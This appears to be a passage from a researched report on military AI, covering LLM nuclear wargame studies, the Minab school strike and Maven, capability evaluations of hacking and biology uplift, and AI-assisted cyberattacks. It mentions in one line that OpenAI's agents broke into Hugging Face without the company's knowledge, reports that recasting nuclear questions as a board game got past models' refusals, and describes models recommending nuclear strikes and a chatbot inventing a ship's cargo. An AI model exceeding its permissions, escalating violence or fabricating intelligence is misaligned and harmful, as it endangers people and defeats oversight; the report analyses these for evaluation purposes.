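All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose the most in the neutral scenario, from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear use made up about 0.1% to 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% of those by GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base had no safety training, so its higher rate suggests that such training made a large difference, though companies do not normally sell models without it. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no human players for comparison, and some of its fictional nations had conflicting goals from the start, which may have caused some of the escalation.

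In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared human experts with language models in a simulated crisis. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the American president on a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, each team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team recommended a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then each simulated whole teams in the same game, with 80 games for each configuration.

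The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This count gives raising defence production the same weight as firing on Chinese boats, so closer agreement did not mean safer advice. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on the boats, and to let the AI weapon run fully automatically, more often than the other two models. Telling it the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made it fire more often, perhaps because the top priority was protecting American troops.

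The models also imitated groups of people badly. Their simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether the imaginary advisers were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". A headquarters that used such a model to simulate a staff debate would hear much less disagreement than a real staff would produce.

### Nuclear crises in 2026

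Newer models plan further ahead than those of 2024, but not all are more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

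At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The most peaceful choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which happened in about 7% of moves. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. Payne's program sometimes replaced a move with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents, and this turned two lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2 into total war.

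GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a time limit. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in only 17% of those without one. A buyer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. However, Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without deadlines, so the stakes and the story changed too. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would isolate the effect of the time limit.

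*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test with less alarming results. The researchers put 151 scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers. They changed the country that the model advised and added sentences about the threat, which made 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that develops military AI for the American government, but they have published the scenarios and answers for others to check.

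In a simulated crisis, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Of the answers for China that the researchers read closely, a quarter referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

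The most troubling result for a headquarters is the models' inconsistency. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed on only 43% of the prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked only once would not know whether the answer was typical. Consistent answers were not necessarily restrained, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often. Behaviour in a crisis also did not predict behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use but rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

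### How much the wording matters

Jensen and colleagues told models that their country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This significantly raised the rate of nuclear threats and use for three of the eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

The language of a prompt can greatly change how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of an imaginary board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Each model received each version of the question 30 times. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 did so in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and all French and Portuguese runs. Five other models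 recommended a strike in most runs in every language.

The language in which a model reasoned seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs with no instruction about which language to reason in, 93% when told to reason in English, and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. An instruction that looks like a harmless technical setting could thus more than double the number of launches. Allies who use the same model in different languages might therefore receive conflicting advice about the same crisis.

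GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results have little in common.

| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a crisis of many turns | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Advise a player who can launch without retaliation | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

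Part of the difference arises because a game with more decisions has more chances of nuclear use. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Payne described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk and warned in some scenarios that the opportunity might not return. Touchent's prompt required a win, did not mention civilians and made a launch the certain way to victory, so a model that launched may only have been following those rules.

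Touchent chose the board-game setting because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. All nine models answered when the same decision was presented as a game. This shows how easily rewording can bypass a model's refusals, but it also makes the launch rates a poor estimate of how often the models would advise a launch if a defence ministry asked them openly.

### From simulations to real headquarters

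A wargame can show that a model can fail in a particular way, and a comparison within one game can isolate a cause, as Touchent's test of reasoning languages did. But the failure rates measured in a game do not apply to a real crisis. Fixed lists of options also leave out much of what governments do. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed conditional cooperation.

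There is also too little evidence about what people would do in the same games. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers, so it is unclear whether 43% agreement is better or worse than a group of experts would achieve. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but the developer has long since replaced those models. A ministry's own system would add secret documents, tools and standing instructions, any of which could change its advice.

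The surveys have the opposite weakness, since they gave real people an artificial task. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade for taking part, whereas an officer approving strikes in Iran had lives at stake and superiors waiting. That pressure could make someone check more carefully or defer more readily. The cadets also worked alone, while a targeting decision may pass through several people, each assuming someone else has checked it.

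None of these experiments gives commanders a language model's advice in a crisis and measures what they then decide. Researchers cannot simply repeat the aircraft test, because an officer who can compare a tail with a chart has no similar reference for judging whether a nuclear threat is wise. They could instead give teams of experts the same crisis and randomly assign each team a restrained AI adviser, an aggressive one or none. If the teams with the aggressive adviser escalated more, the difference would measure how much the AI influenced their decisions, even without a known right answer.

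## The record of AI in war

In a war, nobody assigns units at random to fight with or without AI, and armed forces usually keep their records secret. Official inquiries have publicly explained a few incidents. For most others, the evidence comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. Such evidence is poor for estimating error rates, but it covers conditions that most experiments leave out, such as old databases, deadlines and staff shortages.

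### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot. The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so these are cases of automation rather than machine learning, but they are much better documented than any later case.

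A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms, and they lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace.

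The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suits a mass missile attack, in which people cannot keep up. But in 2003 the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, more than the nine real missiles engaged. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

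### Israel's Lavender

The evidence on Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, is much weaker. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated residents of Gaza by their apparent links to militant groups. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) repeats two of their main claims, that Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets and that one officer spent "20 seconds" on each target and served only as a stamp of approval. The officers also said that a manual check of a sample had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were identified by mistake.

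The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts, software combined data on suspected militants and people approved the strikes. The accounts differ on what the output meant and how carefully officers checked it. The system's logs might resolve these differences, but they are not public.

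### How the United States used Maven against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American planners relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven but now does much more than recognise objects. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can request a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. For a given target, the software can propose a unit, a direction of attack and a weapon. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

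American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Accounts differ on how Anthropic's Claude was used. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, because a model that summarises reports and marks locations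 can influence a target list without writing it.

Officials have consistently said that humans approve strikes. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report, describes the usual process. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. But three people familiar with the process said that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the campaign's speed and scale. Cooper's statement means that a person approved each strike, but it doesn't establish how long that person spent on the decision or what evidence they saw.

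### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Satellite images show that the building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but that a wall was built between the two between 2013 and 2016. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. A verified video shows an American-made Tomahawk missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, and only the United States was using Tomahawks in the conflict.

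Most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to people briefed on it, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data, supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, that still labelled the school as a military target. The agency maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an identification number and an office responsible for keeping its entry up to date.

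An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

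Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave a different account. In Torpey's summary, some users expected Maven itself to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in another program or reached different people.

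The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for confirming that the underlying intelligence is accurate, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Officials told Bloomberg that the command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no member of any such Pentagon team had reviewed the site.

Death tolls differ, partly because they date from different stages of the count. The New York Times and other outlets first quoted Iranian officials. The New Arab later gave a higher figure from state media, and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reported the local prosecutor's final count. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reported a United Nations fact-finding mission's figure. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, spent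 months identifying victims by name, according to an Associated Press article quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

| Origin of the count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian state media, quoted in July | 182 | 168 |
| Minab prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 |
| UN mission, September | At least 156 | Most of the dead |
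| Airwars | 157 named, with a range of 157 to 168 | 123 named |

The best-supported total is about 156 or 157, because the last three counts nearly agree and Airwars has published the names and ages of the people it counted. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports call the building a girls' school.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its final investigation as of 26 November, according to O'Connor. In July it said the work was still under way (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and in September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. The UN mission published a report that found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify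 the target was more serious than negligence. According to Crust News, the State Department dismissed the mission's findings as not credible.

### Whether AI caused the error

No public evidence shows that AI caused the error. The false description of the building was already years old when the war began, and it was in a database that people maintained. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign who said the same.

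AI may still have contributed. Officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and that the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. They named overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and outdated images. Their account is more serious than the March reports suggested, but it concerns how people used the software, not a malfunction. It is also second-hand, based on an unpublished report. Palantir told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault.

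It is unclear whether the school would have been hit without Maven. One former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site was probably already on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. If so, an older planning process could also have chosen it, though perhaps not on the first day. Some public sources go beyond the evidence. In April, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributed the bombing to Maven's recommendations, five months before officials described any overreliance on it.

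In another incident, the error reportedly did start with a model. Torpey describes a special operations analyst who used a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. A better language model might have prevented that mistake, but a better targeting model would not necessarily have saved the school, because a model can rank targets perfectly by the information it has and still recommend a building that the database describes wrongly.

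### Databases and checking procedures as part of the system

Testing Maven against its specification might have revealed no fault relevant to Minab. Its accuracy at recognising objects mattered little there, because planners already had coordinates and a label for the building. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data", and two people familiar with its contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. If some users still expected Maven to catch bad records, nobody had made sure that the software, the contract and the users' training were consistent about who would catch them.

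After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and it has already caught some anomalies. If so, such a check was technically possible but had not been required. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

An assurance case for target selection would therefore need claims about more than the model. The reported failures at Minab suggest at least four.

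| Claim | Possible test | Reported failure at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Records of fixed targets are current | Compare a random sample with recent images | The entry did not reflect a wall built about ten years earlier |
| Corrections reach the target database | Enter a dummy correction in every intelligence tool and trace it | The 2019 note stayed in an unconnected tool |
| Staff act on warnings about old intelligence | Plant outdated records in an exercise and count approvals | Officials ignored repeated warnings |
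| Reviewers have time to look for civilians | Measure reviews at the planned wartime pace | No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site |

The rule of three also applies to databases. To support the claim that fewer than one record in 1,000 wrongly labels a civilian building as military, a team would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen records and find no such error. The result would also go out of date as buildings change.

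Speed affects these checks even when the software makes no mistakes. Fifty analysts who each work ten hours can spend five hours on each of 100 targets, but only half an hour on each of 1,000. Suppose five in every 1,000 records wrongly describe a civilian building as military. Reviewers who catch four of those errors would let one through. If haste meant they caught only two, they would let three through.

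Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the United States failed in its legal duty to take all feasible precautions by relying on outdated intelligence at Minab. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept in *Pentagon Report* (2026) that old images are common but only a starting point. He said targeting staff should corroborate them with other intelligence and examine the site as close to real time as possible.

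### Comparable errors without AI

Militaries made similar mistakes long before they had tools like Maven. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA supplied wrong targeting data based partly on old maps. Military planners assumed the agency had verified the site. In 1991 an American strike on a shelter in Iraq killed more than 400 civilians. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, adds two strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

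Some supporters of military AI think the tools could prevent such errors. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss the school, because software can compare old and new satellite images and search far more public information than an analyst can. Even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for human review. These are good reasons to build and test such checks, but they are not evidence that the targeting tools used in Iran reduced mistakes, since Maven was in use and the school was still among the targets.

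A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer deaths. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit civilians by mistake but allowed three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half. Albergotti accepts that automation could allow deadly errors at scale. A fair comparison would need the error rate and the number of strikes, along with the types of target and how close they were to civilians.

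The American military may not have the records for that comparison. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that machine learning had helped identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later acknowledged his death. A spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication that AI was used in that strike, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

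## Measuring the threat from hostile use of AI

Armed forces know far less about the AI their enemies use than about their own. Governments and AI companies therefore test new models to estimate what those models would add to an attacker's abilities.

Suppose a government worries that criminals could use an AI model to break into a company that supplies its army. Assessors first describe the attackers, for example five people with ordinary hacking skills and a month to work. They choose a threshold, such as a rise in the group's chance of success from 5% to more than 10%. They test the model on networks like the company's and compare the results with what such a group achieves without it, because a model can pass a hard test and still help attackers little more than free tools do. If the model crosses the threshold, its developer adds safeguards. After release, the assessors watch for real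 attacks to check their forecast.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Official thresholds are less exact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Trump administration told AI companies it would review whether new models could be used to make biological weapons, break into classified American systems, or break into the networks that control nuclear weapons. The government wanted assurance that nobody could use the models for these purposes. No number of trials can prove that, so testers would still have to decide which attackers to consider and how much extra risk to accept.

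Companies also set thresholds, a practice Khlaaf and Myers West object to. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company still planned a broad release, but at first only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities. The Information reported that OpenAI had earlier planned to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. A limited release gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool, but it helps much less if another developer soon publishes a comparable model that anyone can download.

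### A capability test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, since a company that warns its model is dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is.

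Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, distinguishes two skills that an attacker needs, finding weaknesses in software and writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of known weaknesses. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). In some earlier comparisons, Mythos had done no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but those comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

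The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear, because no benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more weaknesses because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos is probably better at this skill mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

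Benchmarks also differ in how many attempts they allow. Many count only the first, but OpenAI counts a simulated network attack as successful if any of 16 attempts works. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts would score 10% by the first method and about 81% by the second. The second method is more realistic if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the first if defenders would shut the attacker out after a single failure.

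### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A benchmark score does not show how much a model would help a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured that help in a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked for eight weeks, without teachers, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

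| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks: result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells only: result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Five people completed the core tasks without AI and four did with it, so the forecasters had overestimated both the success rates and the effect of AI. But so few people finished that, as Hong and colleagues calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit fits the data best, though no benefit and a doubling are both possible.

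Participants with AI got further through most of the steps and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video conveys manual skills better than text.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not measure what those of December 2026 could do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate. They were right to measure ability with models that lacked safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. But participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. The trial also left out experts, who can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Sumnima Singh has objected in the magazine AI Frontiers that most studies of AI and biological risk leave them out.

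The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the models, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues also registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not choose a more convenient one afterwards.

### Reports of real attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) repeated the warning on 3 November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by then companies were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation.

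Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models had contributed to this.

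AI can do great harm by letting attackers carry out more attacks, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack one company a year and succeed 5% of the time, which makes ten successful attacks. If AI doubled their success rate, there would be 20. If it left the rate unchanged but let each group attack ten companies, there would be 100, and a test that measured only skill would not detect this larger increase.

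On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning about AI cyberattacks, which had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI sees a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" and published 102 internet addresses to help defenders recognise them (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). ARTEX is a free program that uses AI to test a network's defences by attacking it. Criminals began to abuse it within weeks of its release in July.

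ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. It also cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub stopped offering ARTEX on 8 October, so removing it there did not stop its spread. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

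These warnings are good evidence that criminals use AI, but weak evidence of how much damage it adds. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents occurred. Even an exact count of AI-assisted attacks would not show how much damage AI adds, because criminals might have carried out some of them anyway with older tools. To check a forecast, agencies would need to publish the total number of successful attacks and the harm they caused, using the same definitions each year. Even those figures would be incomplete, because victims often conceal attacks and investigators cannot always tell whether AI was involved.

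### Who tests the models and what they can see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured AI's hacking ability since 2023, building harder tests as models improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. Quinn reported in the technology publication Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

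By December two models had solved AISI's hardest practice network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The network contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in, as a real attacker would. The NCSC, which belongs to Britain's signals intelligence agency, responded with a public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its November report had described tools already in criminal use, which gave criminals no new abilities. The warning does not contradict that report, because it concerned what the best models could do in a test.

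In the United States, the civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023 and can draw on secret knowledge of codebreaking and foreign hackers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". It is unclear how much of this work the AI Security Center does.

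Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA's red teams lost access to Mythos in June because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Without access, an assessor cannot repeat a test or check a new version. The NSA may know more about real attackers than AISI does, but its reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot read its results or question its methods as they can with AISI's published work.

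### Secrecy and outside checking in cryptography

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve in a useful time. AI might find a shortcut, as *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September. An enemy with such a shortcut could read military messages it recorded years earlier.

When a finding threatens no system in use, a company can publish it for others to check. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. According to the specialist blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. Checking the AES result takes more expert work because the result only makes an attack somewhat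 faster.

Later discoveries did affect cryptography in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

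Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot check their claims that their models found encryption flaws. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but a statement it issued with two other agencies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both descriptions would fit a serious weakness that takes years to exploit, but a bank or an army needs more detail to decide which systems to replace first.

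The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by 4 December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request for a pause, but could not establish whether every company complied. The NSA has since disputed that it is slowing AI, Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

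There is a strong case for some secrecy. Replacing encryption takes years, and a published attack would help anyone who wants to read other people's messages in the meantime. VandeHei reports that the companies say they have not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and finish it, and a pause would leave less to steal. Their fear is reasonable, since agents belonging to OpenAI, one of the companies, broke into Hugging Face in July without OpenAI's knowledge.

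The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a code only after many experts have tried to break it, and that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few companies. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports the second point. Anthropic and OpenAI also defend continued testing because it gives defenders time to act.

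Each of these parties has its own interests. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models. The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it may want to keep a weakness in a code secret for reasons that the code's other users do not share.

Outsiders can sometimes check a method that is kept secret. The government could let a few independent cryptographers with security clearances examine the findings and publish a judgement on how serious they are and which systems to replace first. For a complete attack, outsiders could create a test key and ask the company to recover it, which would prove the attack works without revealing how. This test would not work for a weakness that still takes enormous computing power to exploit, unless the method also breaks smaller keys. Even then, experts would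 have to judge how far the result applies to the full-size keys that banks and armies use.

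## Audits and surveys of defence organisations

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can question Pentagon officials and read internal records that other outsiders never see. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how far the Pentagon has carried out its 2020 ethical principles and 2022 implementation pathway.

### Three of ten posts filled

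According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), officials in the Pentagon's AI office told GAO in February 2026 that the department had reported 378 uses of AI. The officials were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher. An incomplete list matters because a central office cannot check whether anyone has tested a system it does not know about.

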